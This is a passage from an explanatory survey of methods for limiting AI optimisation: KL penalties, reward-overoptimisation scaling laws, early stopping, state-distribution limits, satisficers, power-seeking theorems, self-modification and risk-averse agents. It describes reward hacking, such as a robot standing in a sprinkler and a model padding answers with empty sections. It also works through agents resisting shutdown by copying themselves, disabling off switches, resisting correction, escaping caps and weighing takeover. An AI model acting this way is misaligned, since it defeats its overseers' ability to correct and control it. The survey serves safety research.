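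Two models can have the same KL divergence from a base model and still differ greatly in how likely they are to do something terrible. Suppose the base model does it once in a million answers. Best-of-60,000 sampling, which has a divergence of about 10 nats, can make it at most 60,000 times as likely, or 6%, by the same reasoning as for a quantiliser. A model trained by reinforcement learning to the same divergence could do it about 76% of the time. A limit on KL divergence restricts only the average change in log-probability, so nearly all of the divergence can come from making one kind of answer more likely.

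### The gold-standard experiment

To find out how far a model can safely move, researchers need to know how good its answers really are, and human judgements are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for human judgement. They had this "gold" model label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on most of the labels. They then optimised language models against the proxies while tracking the gold score.

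The gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the proxy score kept rising. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that these curves fitted the gold score well:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to each set-up, and this β is unrelated to the strength of the penalty. Roughly, α describes the initial gain and β how quickly the proxy goes wrong. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. The other curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000.

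Larger proxy reward models did better. Their α and β changed smoothly with size, so the experimenters could predict the highest gold score achievable with a proxy of a given size. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance.

The size of the language model mattered much less. Models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same KL divergence. This is mildly encouraging evidence that a cap would keep working as systems grow, but Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes. They also warn that their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and that the curves may not hold for models that can.

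A distance that is safe for one training method isn't necessarily safe for another. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same amount of improvement or decline. Some changes to a model add to its divergence without affecting either score, while a small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour a lot. A regulator who set a single limit in nats for all training methods would therefore be much stricter with some than with others.

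Surprisingly, models trained with the KL penalty had the same gold score at any given divergence as models trained without it, so the penalty worked like early stopping. It also widened the gap between proxy and gold scores, and Gao and colleagues left it out of their other reinforcement learning experiments. They caution that the penalty's effect may depend on their training settings.

### What later experiments changed

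The decline also occurs without a separate reward model. Direct alignment methods train a language model directly on human comparisons, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve fits them too. When GPT-4 judged quality, the curve had half the error of a quadratic one. Correcting for the models' tendency to write longer answers didn't remove the decline and may have made it worse.

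For best-of-n, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which optimising an imperfect proxy harder must eventually reduce true quality. It also proposes a procedure, HedgeTune, for finding the best value of a parameter such as n. In its experiments, limiting optimisation in this way worked better than ordinary best-of-n.

Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the safe distance depends on the amount of human feedback. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If K is the KL allowance and M the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, the achievable improvement grows roughly as

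√(min{log M, K}).

Once K passes about log M, a larger allowance brings no further benefit and risks a decline.

The rule comes from a theoretical model in which the true values of different answers are independent draws from a normal distribution, so comparing two answers gives no information about a third. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the best of N such draws is typically no more than √(2 log N) standard deviations above average. In the simplest case, where every answer suits every prompt, 300 comparisons can support an improvement of at most 3.6 standard deviations and a useful allowance of about 6.4 nats. With 300,000 comparisons, the maximum improvement rises to 5.2 standard deviations and the useful allowance only about doubles, to 13.3 nats.

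Real answers aren't independent, but the rule still explained 97% to 99% of the variation when Aouad and colleagues tested it with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. This was true for both best-of-n and direct reweighting of the model's answers. If the rule also holds for human feedback, developers can't expect to get much more safe optimisation just by collecting more comparisons of the same kind.

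Collecting fresh comparisons may help more. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would raise the final gold score by βd log k. They assume, but didn't test, that the constants stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up.

All these experiments find the peak using an evaluation that the training process doesn't optimise, which is an option only where going past the peak does little harm. The gold model also doesn't capture any gap between what human labellers choose and what people want.

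### Stopping before the decline

A developer who knows roughly how wrong the proxy might be can stop training early without consulting a judge. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) prove this with a geometric argument in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates give how often it takes each action in each state. A reward function is a direction in this space, and the proxy's error is the angle between its direction and that of the true reward.

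A walker in a fenced field wants to go as far as possible in some direction, but she knows only that it lies within 30 degrees of north. Walking north is safe, since it must take her some way in that direction. When she reaches a fence, she can get further north only by walking along it. If the fence runs 50 degrees from north, her path is at most 80 degrees from the direction she wants, so she is still making progress. If it runs 70 degrees from north, the angle could be 100 degrees, and she might be moving backwards. The fences correspond to limits on what policies can do in a given environment.

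The walker should stop when a step takes her less than half as far north as an unobstructed step would, because the sine of 30 degrees is 0.5. For a proxy that is at most an angle θ from the true reward, training should stop when the gain in proxy reward per unit of distance falls below sin θ times its greatest possible value. Training past that point would lower the score on at least one reward function consistent with what the developer knows. If the rate of gain falls steadily during training, as it does for an idealised optimiser, stopping there gives the best worst-case result.

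Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small artificial worlds, including grids of up to 14 by 14 squares. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments without the rule and in none with it. But stopping early gave up an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the kind and size of the environment. The rule guards against every possible true reward within the angle, and most of those would have kept rising.

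The guarantee depends on the developer's estimate of θ. If the true angle is larger, the result can be as bad as without early stopping. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from the amount of training data or from expert judgements of the true reward. That is reasonable when experts can judge a representative range of behaviour. But if nobody has thought of a system's most dangerous strategies, a bound on θ is as hard to justify as the safety margin that Maier and colleagues asked for. The method also requires estimates of how often the policy takes each action in each state, which may be hard to obtain and noisy in a large environment.

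### Rare answers with enormous scores

KL penalties can fail in a different way when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a model can then get an arbitrarily high average proxy score while staying arbitrarily close to the base model.

Suppose the base model's answers score above t with probability 1/t³. An answer that scores above a million then appears once in 10¹⁸ answers. If training raises this to once in 100,000 and changes nothing else, the average score rises by at least 10. The KL divergence is only about 0.0003 nats, because the model behaves like the base model in 99,999 answers out of 100,000. If those high scores are errors, people don't benefit from the higher average. Producing still higher scores, but less often, can raise the average further with a smaller divergence.

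"Catastrophic" here means that the model ends up no more useful than the base model, not that it does great harm. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if true value has light tails, a model very close to the base model has nearly the same average value. The KL cap then still protects the user, but the optimisation adds almost no value.

The same mathematics is more worrying when harm itself is heavy-tailed. Suppose the probability that an answer does more than t dollars of damage is now 1/t³. The base model then does $1.50 of damage on average, and the same shift of 0.0003 nats would add at least $10 to that. A quantiliser with the same divergence could raise the base model's average by at most 0.03%.

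Kwa and colleagues show that the average true value can rise without limit as the KL penalty weakens, provided that the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and that true value is itself light-tailed and has no maximum. To test whether tails are light in practice, they examined two open reward models, scoring 30,000 random sequences and 16,000 sequences written by a chatbot. Most of the results looked light-tailed, and one was ambiguous. They also searched for sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best one in 1% of answers would have added more than 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by only about 0.02.

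These tests suggest that the extreme failure is unlikely for those reward models, although the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible sequences. Kwa and colleagues think that even with heavy tails, ordinary training might not reach the low-KL solution. They note that light tails don't explain Gao and colleagues' results, in which true quality declined. They suggest that errors and quality were probably not independent, so answers with inflated proxy scores were often bad.

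A developer can rule out enormous scores by putting a maximum on the reward. This is harmless if large scores are always mistakes. But if the reward also had a minimum, a trading agent would have no reason to prefer losing $1 million to losing $1 billion when both losses fell below it.

### What the base model can't rule out

A KL cap keeps the trained model close to its base model, which itself only imitates people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) that this matters most in new situations, where a careful imitator has to be uncertain about what people would do.

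Their proof uses an idealised imitator that combines every computable explanation of human behaviour, with more weight on shorter ones. One explanation might be that people will carry on as usual. Another is that they will do so until the start of 2031, and from then on do whatever gets the agent the most reward. Both fit the data from before 2031 equally well. If the second takes 40 more bits to write as a program, it gets about 2⁻⁴⁰ times as much weight as the first. An agent can therefore wait until 2031 and then pursue its reward for a total penalty of about 40 bits, however long it continues.

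More data from before 2031 won't rule this out. Some simple events will happen for the first time in that data, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that still hasn't happened grows extraordinarily slowly. The safe KL allowance therefore hardly grows with the amount of training data. A quantiliser based on a learned imitator has a related problem, since its bound depends on the harm the imitator would do, which may be greater than the harm people would do.

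Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model. Their agent played a teacher in a conversation, and a second program rewarded it for how positive the student's replies sounded. They limited the agent's KL divergence from Mixtral to 10 or 20 nats per conversation. With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the program scored an empty reply as neutral, which was worth half the maximum reward. Most of the KL divergence came in the first few replies, because once the conversation was silent, Mixtral also predicted more silence.

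A divergence limit of 10 nats lets an agent reliably produce a behaviour that the base model shows in about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one human teacher in 22,000 would keep answering remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. GPT-3.5 judged the original Mixtral the better teacher in 85% of comparisons with the 10-nat agents and 89% with the 20-nat agents. The problem was no smaller in longer conversations, so a limit on the average divergence per word would be misleading.

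The experiment is less dramatic than the theorem, because silence is not dangerous and Mixtral is not the ideal reasoner in the proof. But it shows that a trained agent can find a simple behaviour to which its base model assigns a far higher probability than people do, and that a fairly small allowance for departing from the base model is enough to make that behaviour permanent.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It keeps a set of plausible explanations of human behaviour and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. These probabilities may add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a person for help. If the true explanation is in the set, any agent within a given KL distance of this imitator is also within that distance of the people it imitates, so it cannot take an action that they would never take. Nobody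 yet knows how to build a practical version, and Cohen and colleagues expect the approach to allow only "decently-superhuman performance".

### Limiting where an agent ends up

When an agent acts over many steps, small changes in each action can add up to a large change in the world. If a program gives a diabetic patient slightly less insulin than usual at every step, each dose may look close to normal practice while the patient's blood sugar drifts far outside the healthy range. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) therefore limits how often the agent reaches unusual states, as well as which actions it takes there.

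They also replace KL with the chi-squared (χ²) divergence, which penalises large increases in probability much more severely. In the heavy-tailed example above, the shift with a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats has a χ² divergence of about 100 million.

Their theorem starts from a proxy whose correlation with the true reward is r under the base policy's behaviour. With gains measured in standard deviations of each reward under that policy, it states that

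true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)).

With an r of 0.9, a proxy gain of 1 and a χ² of 2, the true reward must improve by at least 0.43 standard deviations. Once χ² passes about 5.3, the same proxy gain no longer guarantees any improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues show that almost no limit on actions alone can provide a general guarantee of this kind.

The table gives the median true reward in four simulated tasks, where higher is better. In the tomato task, a watering robot can earn a high proxy reward by standing in a sprinkler, where all the plants look watered.

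| Task | Base policy | No limit | KL limit on actions | χ² limit on states and actions | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Limiting states helped most with insulin, where limiting actions brought no improvement over the base policy. In the pandemic task, the new limit avoided disaster but achieved only about a tenth of the possible gain. The table also somewhat overstates the benefit of all the limits, because it uses whichever penalty strength gave the highest true reward, and a designer who can't measure the true reward can't choose the strength that way.

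For a chatbot that gives a single answer, limiting states is equivalent to limiting actions. Laidlaw and colleagues expected the two to differ once developers trained language models to use tools and hold long conversations. A limit on states is harder to enforce, though. A program can directly calculate how much two models' next-word predictions differ, but Laidlaw and colleagues had to train another neural network to estimate how unusual the agent's states were.

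### Reasoning models and the missing penalty

It is no longer safe to assume that all cutting-edge language models are trained with a KL penalty towards a predictive base model, although Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they were. Developers now train reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought, by rewarding them for correct answers to problems that a program can check. DeepSeek-R1, a prominent reasoning model, used an algorithm that kept the penalty, but some later systems dropped it.

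One of these is the open training system that *DAPO* (2025) describes. The paper says the restriction "is not necessary" because a model learning to reason at length moves far from its starting point anyway. Since learned reward models are prone to exploitation, the system replaces them with a rule that gives 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one. This is a sensible reason to worry less about the proxy in mathematics, where a checker can compare an answer with the known solution, but it does not limit how far the model's other behaviour may change during training.

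Dropping the penalty can also make training collapse. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that this happened easily, and that a penalty strength of just 0.0001 fixed the problem. The paper suggests that this may be specific to spatial reasoning.

Even a small penalty can make a difference in theory. When a checker only marks answers right or wrong, many models could get a perfect score, including one that gives the same correct answer every time. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a KL penalty selects one of them. By the reweighting formula for RLHF, as the penalty shrinks towards zero, the ideal solution becomes the base model with its wrong answers removed. If the base model is right one time in eight, each correct answer becomes eight times as likely, which is 3 bits of selection. The ideal solution therefore has the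 same kind of bound as a quantiliser, with q equal to the base model's success rate. The bound is weak for very hard problems, since a success rate of one in a million allows about 20 bits. Real training also only approximates the ideal solution.

A checkable reward is still a proxy when developers want something besides the right answer. In the spatial reasoning experiments, the model sometimes left its reasoning section empty and gave only an answer. The developers added a reward for length, and the model then met it in some of its later answers by adding more empty sections.

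## Satisficers and other agents of limited rationality

Quantilisers and KL penalties keep an agent close to a base distribution, so someone first has to find a safe one. A satisficer doesn't need one, because it accepts any plan that meets a set standard. Its appeal is that it stops at "good enough", whereas in many stories about superintelligence the disaster comes from a machine that pushes its goal to an extreme. Its safety depends on which other plans meet the standard, and on whether it would keep satisficing if it could change itself.

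### What meets the standard

Let C be the set of plans open to the agent, and EU(c) the expected utility of plan c, meaning the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A satisficer with threshold t accepts every plan in the set

{ c in C : EU(c) ≥ t }.

This does not specify which acceptable plan the agent carries out. Simon's decision-maker takes the first one it finds. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) uses a version that picks an acceptable plan at random.

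A threshold on expected utility is different from a cap on utility. Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an article from a reference site on AI alignment, gives the example of an AI whose utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. Painting a second car gains it nothing. But if it maximises expected utility, it still prefers a 0.9999 chance of a pink car to a 0.999 chance, and it would use any amount of matter and energy to raise the chance slightly. An AI that accepts any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.95 can paint one car and stop, but it can also choose a plan with a 0.99999999 chance, which also meets the threshold.

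Suppose a satisficer must be 99.9% certain of producing at least 100 usable paperclips by Friday, and its machine spoils one clip in a hundred. If it makes exactly 100, the chance that all of them are usable is only 37%. Making 104 raises the chance of having at least 100 usable clips to 99.6%, and making 105 raises it to 99.93%. The agent can therefore meet the standard by making five spares, the kind of modest plan its designer had in mind.

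If there is also a 0.2% chance that someone switches the agent off before it finishes, it can't succeed more than 99.8% of the time, however many spares it makes. To reach 99.9%, it has to make a shutdown less likely, perhaps by copying itself to another computer. If the standard were 99%, it wouldn't need to do this, because 104 clips would be enough even with the risk of a shutdown. A designer who knows the risks an agent faces can therefore weaken its incentive to secure resources by asking for less certainty.

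But no standard, however low, excludes the maximiser's plan. An agent that seizes the world's steel and disables its own off switch will still meet a target of 100 paperclips. The threshold sets only a minimum that the agent's plans must reach, so it doesn't provide the upper limit needed to cap optimisation power.

A satisficer's threshold can also allow too many failures for high-stakes work such as running a hospital. Arbital's *Other-izing* describes an agent with a threshold of 0.95 that has found a policy worth 0.98. By the formula above, the agent could do something worth nothing about 3% of the time, follow that policy otherwise, and still meet its threshold.

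### Pac-Man and the meaning of "most goals"

If a satisficer may choose either the modest plan or the extreme one, it matters which kind is more common among the plans it accepts. This question is close to the subject of a group of theorems about instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals would all seek power and resources because they would find them useful.

Alexander Turner and colleagues proved the best known of these theorems in 2021, for agents that choose perfectly. Turner (2022) summarises it in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* as showing that, in a range of environments, most reward functions have an optimal policy that keeps the agent's options open and avoids deactivation. The power of a situation here means how well an agent starting from it could do on average across a wide range of possible goals.

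Turner and Tadepalli then asked whether the agent has to be perfect. Their simplest example is a moment in the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he survives and can get either a cherry or an apple. A goal assigns the values 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes, so there are six possible goals. The table shows how many of the six make each kind of agent more likely to survive than to die.

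| Decision rule | Survival likelier | Equally likely | Death likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the best outcome | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Take the worst outcome | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Favour better outcomes, with some randomness | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Satisfice, accepting anything worth 3 or more | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Ignore the goal and pick at random | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Each of these agents survives two times in three, averaged over the six orders, because two of the three outcomes require survival and shuffling the values gives each outcome the same chance of being chosen. The tendency to survive comes from the number of outcomes that require it, so an agent doesn't lose it by trying less hard.

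These theorems use "most goals" in an unusual sense. Each goal belongs to a collection of all the versions made by shuffling which outcome gets which value. For two sets of outcomes A and B, an agent tends to choose B over A by a factor of n if, in every such collection, the versions that make it likelier to choose B outnumber those that make it likelier to choose A by at least n to one. Versions that make A and B equally likely don't count for either side, so the satisficer passes the test in Pac-Man even though four of the six versions are ties.

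This definition doesn't account for how probable each goal is. A goal that a careful designer would choose counts the same as a version of it that swaps the values of a cured patient and a dead one. The theorems therefore don't imply that most of the goals people would write down, or that training would produce, lead to power-seeking.

Turner and Tadepalli's proof covers any decision rule they call retargetable. A rule is retargetable from A to B by a factor of n if, whenever a goal makes the agent favour A, n different shuffles of that goal make it favour B, with no two starting goals producing the same shuffled goal. A rule that always takes the same action, whatever the goal, isn't retargetable. A rule that depends only on the expected utility of the options is retargetable by a factor of n if relabelling outcomes can turn A into n different parts of B. For example, if going right leads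 to 500 times as many outcomes as going left, the factor is 500.

The result covers quantilisers only when the base distribution makes every option equally likely. A designer relying on the quantiliser's safety bound wouldn't choose that distribution, because the bound requires a safe base distribution. A quantiliser based on human behaviour might rarely seek power, because people rarely do, and the theorem doesn't show otherwise. The result for best-of-n sampling also assumes that every option is equally likely to be drawn, whereas developers draw their samples from a language model.

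The conclusion also depends on whether the goal assigns values to actions or to final outcomes. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player starts with five possible actions, one of which is to climb down a ladder. If the goal assigns values to these opening actions, most versions of it favour one of the other four. Turner and Tadepalli imagine that climbing down is the only way to stay alive. By the same counting argument, most versions of the goal then lead the agent to its death, whereas most goals about final outcomes would have it climb down.

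An agent must also be able to reach the outcomes that power makes available. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, explored too poorly to leave the game's first room, whatever the reward for items elsewhere. A later algorithm, Go-Explore, can search far more of the level, which should make it much more retargetable. In 2022, Turner and Tadepalli similarly explained that trained agents didn't fight to stay switched on because the agents couldn't learn anything so complicated. They speculate that agents will be able to as training methods improve. If so, better training would remove the protection that the agents' lack of ability gave in 2022, and replacing a maximiser with a satisficer would offer little.

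### From useful power to catastrophic power

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts the mathematics but disputes what it shows. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Even if power would be useful to an agent, the agent might not pursue it, or might not pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. The argument for catastrophe depends on showing that it would go that far, but the 2021 theorem is mainly about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown.

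Seizing the world's steel met the paperclip satisficer's threshold because its utility function counted only paperclips. If the function also subtracted a large amount for harming people, the plan would fall below the threshold and the agent would reject it. A satisficer with good enough values is therefore safe from extreme plans, but that safety comes mostly from its values rather than from satisficing.

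Thorstad also complains that the theorems assume nothing about designers. They show at most that designers need to use some judgement when they choose a goal, which nobody denies. Turner goes further in the abstract of his thesis, writing that because most goals conflict with ours, an agent "would very probably resist correction". Inferring that probability from a count of goals requires a premise the theorems don't supply, roughly that the goals training produces are spread fairly evenly over the shuffled versions. People who fear misaligned AI have other reasons to expect training to go wrong, such as the failures of proxy objectives, but those arguments need their own evidence.

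A defender of the theorems can answer that avoiding shutdown is bad enough. An agent that does nothing more than keep itself running takes away its designers' means of correcting it, which makes any later mistake harder to repair. This is a good reason to study the theorems, but a defender who gives it concedes that the theorems alone don't show that catastrophe would follow.

Thorstad also objects that the models describe agents clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to grasp why they shouldn't. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) reports asking GPT-4o, which he calls far from the best model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible. He asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up its research. It refused, giving moral reasons. One reply to this kind of evidence, found in Turner's thesis,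 is that an AI may know exactly what people want and still not do it. A refusal in conversation is good evidence that the model understands the objection, but weaker evidence about what a more capable system would do when it was acting on a goal and nobody had asked the question.

In the same paper, Thorstad describes how badly wrong an agent's values would have to be for the agent to be dangerous. An AI that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea is misaligned but not dangerous. A dangerous AI would have to give far too little weight to human disempowerment, or value something else so much that an achievable amount of it outweighed disempowerment. He calls the second fault "rapid swamping", and it is the one that a limit on what an agent wants might prevent.

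Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a position between Turner and Thorstad. He concludes that there is at least some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals. But the claim may not help much with prediction, because we can't always rank an agent's options by how much power they give.

### Whether an agent would keep its cap

An agent that can rewrite its own program might remove a cap even if no person touched it. A decision method is reflectively consistent if an agent using it would approve of continuing to use it. It is reflectively stable if the agent would also decline to replace it. According to Arbital, satisficing is consistent but not stable. If the agent accepts any plan with an expected utility of at least t, and expects that a maximising version of itself would achieve at least t, then turning itself into a maximiser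 is an acceptable plan, though remaining a satisficer may be acceptable too.

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, titled a 2011 post on this subject *Satisficers want to become maximisers*. The word "want" is open to objection, because the agent in this argument is only indifferent to becoming one. Armstrong later wrote that the real problem with satisficers is that their behaviour is undefined.

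An agent that is indifferent to becoming a maximiser is less worrying than one that wants to become one, but how much less depends on how it chooses. If it picks at random among a million acceptable plans, only one of which involves becoming a maximiser, it will very rarely become one. If it takes the first acceptable plan it thinks of, the outcome depends on the order in which it thinks of them. It may even have a positive reason to change. The agent with the paperclips might be unable to work out how to reach 99.9% by itself, and handing the job to a better planner might be the only acceptable plan it can find.

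An agent can escape its limit without altering itself, by building another agent. Arbital observes that a sufficiently intelligent but lazy person might build an AI to do a job because building it took less effort than doing the job. A limit on an agent's own effort doesn't restrict what it builds, so the limit would also have to cover the optimisation done by its creations.

Quantilisers do better here. If one in a billion plans written by human traders would replace the program with a maximiser, then a quantiliser that keeps the top 1% would carry out such a plan at most once in ten million times. The agent therefore can't treat the change as just another acceptable plan, though this falls short of full reflective stability.

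Whether agents would preserve their goals is also in dispute. The usual argument is that an agent will protect its goal because it is more likely to achieve the goal if its future self still has it. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025), Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler deny that rationality requires this. On their account, an agent is irrational if it fails to take a necessary means to a goal it has, but an agent that abandons its goal no longer has it, so it doesn't fail in this way. Choosing which goals to have involves a different kind of rationality, and they argue that instrumental convergence isn't about that kind.

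One reply is that the agent still has its goal when it decides whether to abandon it. A paperclip maker that predicts the consequences of each action will notice that giving up on paperclips leads to fewer of them, and will rank that action low. This shows that an agent built to plan this way would keep its goal, but not that every rational agent must be built like that. If Southan et al. are right, their conclusion is less reassuring than it looks, because an agent with no rational duty to keep a bad goal also has no such duty to keep a good one, or a limit that its designers wrote into it.

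*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) shows that whether an agent changes its own goal can depend on how it is designed. Its example is an AI that plays chess through a text interface with a bug that lets the AI rewrite its goal. If the AI judges the future by whatever goal it will have then, it rewrites the goal so that every outcome gets the highest score, and then loses interest in chess. If it ignores how a rewrite would affect its later moves, it is indifferent to rewriting itself and might damage itself by accident. If it predicts how a rewrite would change its behaviour and judges that behaviour by its present goal, it leaves the goal alone, because it would win fewer games with a different one.

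They prove that an agent of this last kind makes only harmless changes if it starts out choosing perfectly. Its later decisions are as good, by the standard of its original goal, as its first ones would have been. The drawback is that it will resist its designers if they discover a mistake in the goal and try to correct it.

The theorem gives some protection to a limit that is part of the agent's goal, but none to a limit on how well the agent searches for plans. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible but can examine only a thousand plans a day would usually get more paperclips if it removed that restriction.

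### Imperfect agents that can rewrite themselves

No real agent chooses perfectly. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) examined what happens to the guarantee if the agent is slightly imperfect in one of four ways: it may choose actions slightly worse than the best, have a slightly wrong goal, hold slightly inaccurate beliefs about its surroundings, or discount the future too steeply. The ability to self-modify can make misalignment grow exponentially over time only in the first case.

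In their model the agent can earn between 0 and 1 at each step, and it multiplies the value of each later step by a further factor of γ, which is less than 1. The most it can ever expect to earn is 1/(1 − γ). Suppose its choices at the start may fall short of the best by a total of ε. By step t, its self-modifications may have made it worse, by its original goal, by as much as

the smaller of ε/γᵗ⁻¹ and 1/(1 − γ).

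The reason is that the agent gives very little weight to the distant future. A loss of δ that begins at step t counts as only γᵗ⁻¹δ at the start, so the agent can tolerate any δ for which γᵗ⁻¹δ ≤ ε. With γ at 0.99, the agent can earn at most 100. If ε is 0.01, the possible loss is about 0.03 after 100 steps and 1.5 after 500. After about 920 steps, the agent may be earning nothing. With γ at 0.9, it could reach that point after 66 steps.

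A satisficer fits this description if its standard is just below the best it could achieve. It will accept a plan that turns it into something useless in the distant future, because it considers the loss negligible.

With the other imperfections, the agent still does what it judges best, so it has no reason to change itself in ways it considers harmful. The largest possible loss doesn't grow with time, but it can still be large. If the agent's goal is wrong by up to 0.01 at each step, it can lose at most 2 out of 100. But if its beliefs are off by up to one percentage point, the bound on its loss is 99.5 out of 100. Tětek and colleagues prove that this bound is at most twice the true worst case, so some agents with beliefs this close to accurate lose about half of what they could have earned.

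These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every slightly imperfect agent would decay. They assume that the agent can rewrite itself in any way at any time and that nobody corrects it. If the designers discount the future as steeply as the agent does, they too have lost only ε by that measure. The result matters when the designers care about the distant future and included discounting only to make the calculations manageable. It also means that making an agent choose less well doesn't automatically make it safer, because the guarantee against harmful self-modification holds for an agent that chooses perfectly but not for one that chooses slightly worse.

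### Limiting what the agent wants

A designer can try to limit an agent's desires and leave its abilities alone. Such an agent might be extremely capable but have little use for power. Because the limit is part of the goal, an agent that protects its goal would also protect the limit.

An earlier theorem, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, suggests why this might help. As Thorstad explains it, they imagine a universe divided into regions, and an agent that adds up the value it gets from each. Suppose the agent could lose at most c by ruining the region where people live. If taking resources from that region would let it gain more than c elsewhere, its best plan will take them. An agent that always wants more may have no limit on what it could gain elsewhere. But if fully satisfying an agent's other desires would gain it less than c, the trade is never worthwhile. Thorstad mentions bounded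 utilities and risk aversion as simple repairs that the theorem's defenders would have to rule out.

#### Aspiration-based agents

The mathematician Jobst Heitzig and his collaborators have worked on agents that aim for a range instead of a maximum. The person in charge might ask for an expected total of 100 to 105 paperclips. The agent looks for a plan with an expected result in that range. If necessary, it mixes a plan that would produce too many with one that would produce too few. At each step it sets a new range for the remaining work, so that the expected total stays within the range requested.

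Unlike a satisficer's threshold, the range has an upper end, so a plan to turn the Earth into paperclips falls outside it. However, the range doesn't restrict the method, so an agent could seize a steelworks, disable its own off switch and produce exactly 102 paperclips. The designer therefore needs further criteria for choosing among the plans that hit the target, such as a preference for plans with few side effects. Nearly all the plans a weak agent can think of may be harmless, in which case these criteria hardly matter. A very capable agent can think of many more plans, so its safety depends on the criteria.

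Turner's own method, attainable utility preservation, could serve as one such criterion. It rewards an agent for doing its task and penalises it for changing its ability to do a range of other tasks. An agent that gained control of a steelworks would be able to do many new things, so it would be penalised. The method produced cautious behaviour in small grid worlds and in larger simulations based on Conway's Game of Life, and in the early experiments it worked even when the other tasks were random. Turner doesn't claim that it reliably prevents power-seeking. According to Arbital, an agent trying as hard as possible to have no impact might also find flaws in the measure of impact, so designers would want it to pursue that aim mildly too.

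#### Risk-averse agents

Proposals from 2026 would make AIs risk-averse, so that they prefer a modest but certain payment to a gamble on taking control. Suppose an AI can either cooperate and receive a small, certain amount of resources, or attempt a takeover that brings a million units if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The table gives the chance of success above which the AI would prefer to attempt a takeover, depending on how much it values x units.

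| Value of x units | If cooperation pays 1 unit | If cooperation pays 9 units |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0.0001% | 0.0009% |
| √x | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| x/(x + 1) | 50% | 90% |

An AI that values every unit equally will gamble on almost any chance of success. With the last formula, the value of extra resources levels off quickly, and nine units give the AI 90% of the maximum value it could get, so it would cooperate unless it was more than 90% sure of success.

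This works only while a takeover is uncertain. An AI that was 99% sure of winning would attempt one even in the bottom right-hand cell of the table. Risk aversion could make matters worse if the AI thought people might break their promises or switch it off, because leaving them in charge would then be the risky choice. The design raises the level of ability at which an AI becomes dangerous, perhaps by a lot, but we still need evidence that the AI is below that level.

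#### Satisfying cheap desires

Another proposal from 2026 concerns AIs that have already acquired goals nobody intended. Some of these goals might be easy to satisfy. For example, an AI might care about a high score on its current task, which its developers can easily record. If they gave it the score regardless of how it behaved, it would have less reason to deceive them or to seize the computer that stores the score.

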